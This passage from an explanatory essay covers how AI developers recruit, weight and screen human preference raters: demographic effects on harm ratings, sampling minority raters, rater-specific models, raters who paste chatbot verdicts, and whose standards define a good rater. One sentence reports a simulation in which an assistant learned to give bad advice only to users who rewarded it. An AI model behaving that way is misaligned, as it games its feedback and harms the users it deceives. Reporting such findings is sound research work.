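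Results from PluriHarms suggest why matching a population's demographics may have limited effects. In Li and colleagues' analysis, raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or about 7% when the researchers allowed traits to act in combination. The content of the requests explained about 27%. The requests were bound to account for much of the variation because the researchers chose them to range from benign to harmful. Still, two people with the same age, education and politics could easily disagree, and a sample balanced on those traits would not reveal why.

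Broader recruitment can also be wasted if the developer averages everyone's ratings. Ivey and colleagues' own method estimates a separate set of right answers for each group while screening for careless raters within it. In their simulation, it recovered the views of both groups, although less accurately for the minority.

When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five judgments per item were enough for 92% accuracy on its views, but at 10%, even 15 weren't enough. With random assignment, there is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none of five raters belongs to a group making up 10% of the pool, and a 21% chance with 15 raters. Ivey and colleagues therefore recommend making sure that each group judges enough items, rather than just collecting more judgments overall. A developer who assigned at least two minority raters to every item would need far fewer judgments.

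They then trained small text classifiers on real data labeled by people of known age, race, gender and education. Separating the groups helped the classifiers predict how each group would rate politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness, perhaps because opinions about offensive language varied as much within groups as between them.

*PrefMoE* (2026) comes closer to testing pool size directly. It kept the total number of comparisons fixed and varied how many annotators supplied them. Reward models that applied one set of standards to all annotators got worse as the pool grew. The paper's own model, which sends different kinds of preference to different sub-models, stayed about as good.

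Adding raters made a trained system worse in this study, which is a rare result. The researchers attribute it to the new raters' conflicting standards rather than careless labeling. A method designed to filter out wrong labels helped little. But the systems were learning to control simulated bodies, a task with measurable goals, so the result is only suggestive for assistants that answer questions.

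Developers can go further and model each rater. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individual raters significantly improved predictions of their harm ratings, though much room for improvement remained. But better predictions of a rater's scores don't necessarily make a better assistant. In a simulation by Williams and colleagues, an assistant learned to give bad advice only to the users who rewarded it, and an assistant tuned to each user could do the same. Ghafouri and colleagues add that developers should first establish that a person has stable preferences to learn.

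### Raters who paste in AI output

A rater can also ask a chatbot which response is better and submit its choice. It is hard to know how many raters do this, because a comparison normally records only a click and leaves no text for a detector to examine. Developers can look for it more easily when raters must write example answers or explain their choices.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested two AI-text detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. Pangram identified 97% of the passages that AI models wrote from instructions, and GPTZero identified 91%. Pangram never labeled a human passage as AI. But it caught only 3% of passages from fine-tuned models, and GPTZero caught none. A hurried rater is unlikely to fine-tune a model, so the results for models given only instructions may be more relevant. However, those passages were up to 450 words long, and a rater's one-line reason contains much less text for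 a detector to analyze.

Verdicts copied from a chatbot can do more harm than random clicks because raters who use the same chatbot share its biases. The usual quality checks could make this worse. These raters agree with one another almost perfectly and may also give the same verdict when an item is repeated, so a consistency filter could keep them and the Dawid-Skene method could give them extra weight. Comparing raters' choices with those of popular chatbots might expose them, but it would also flag people who honestly agree with the chatbot.

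A developer who pays for human judgments usually wants to learn what people prefer, or to check an AI's judgments independently. Verdicts that raters paste from an AI serve neither purpose, and the developer may not know which labels to discount. AI labels aren't necessarily bad, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* used them openly.

### Whose standards decide who is a good rater

Any method of choosing good raters needs a standard, which the developer usually supplies. Critics can fairly object that a developer who keeps only the raters who agree with its own answers will learn its own preferences and then describe them as human ones. Coyne accepts testing raters against the designers' answers when the raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment. But when raters are meant to represent the public, Coyne considers it inappropriate even to test whether they agree with each other, because people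 can be expected to disagree.

The objection is much weaker for questions of fact. Someone who asks for the dose of a medicine wants the right dose, so using a pharmacist as the rater serves that person's values. The objection is strongest for taste. A general reader who enjoys a passage full of clichés isn't making a mistake, so a developer who replaces that reader with a trained writer is choosing one taste over another. Leaving the pool unselected isn't neutral either, because the result then depends on who happens to sign up or vote.

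Coyne recommends splitting the task so that each part can go to suitable raters. MultiPref already records separate judgments of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. For the wine stain, someone who knows about carpets could judge whether cold water and dish soap will work, and ordinary users could judge whether they would welcome a joke with the advice. The wording of the question should also fit its purpose. Coyne contrasts asking "Which best fits company policy?", where the rater stands in for the developer, with asking whether most people would find an answer offensive.

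The developer still influences the result when the task is split, because someone has to decide how much each part counts. Some qualities are also hard to split. Whether a request is harmful depends partly on what could go wrong and partly on how much risk a person thinks is acceptable. Li and colleagues found that more educated raters tended to give lower harm ratings, as did men and liberals. A developer who required a college degree to get more competent raters might therefore also get a more permissive assistant.
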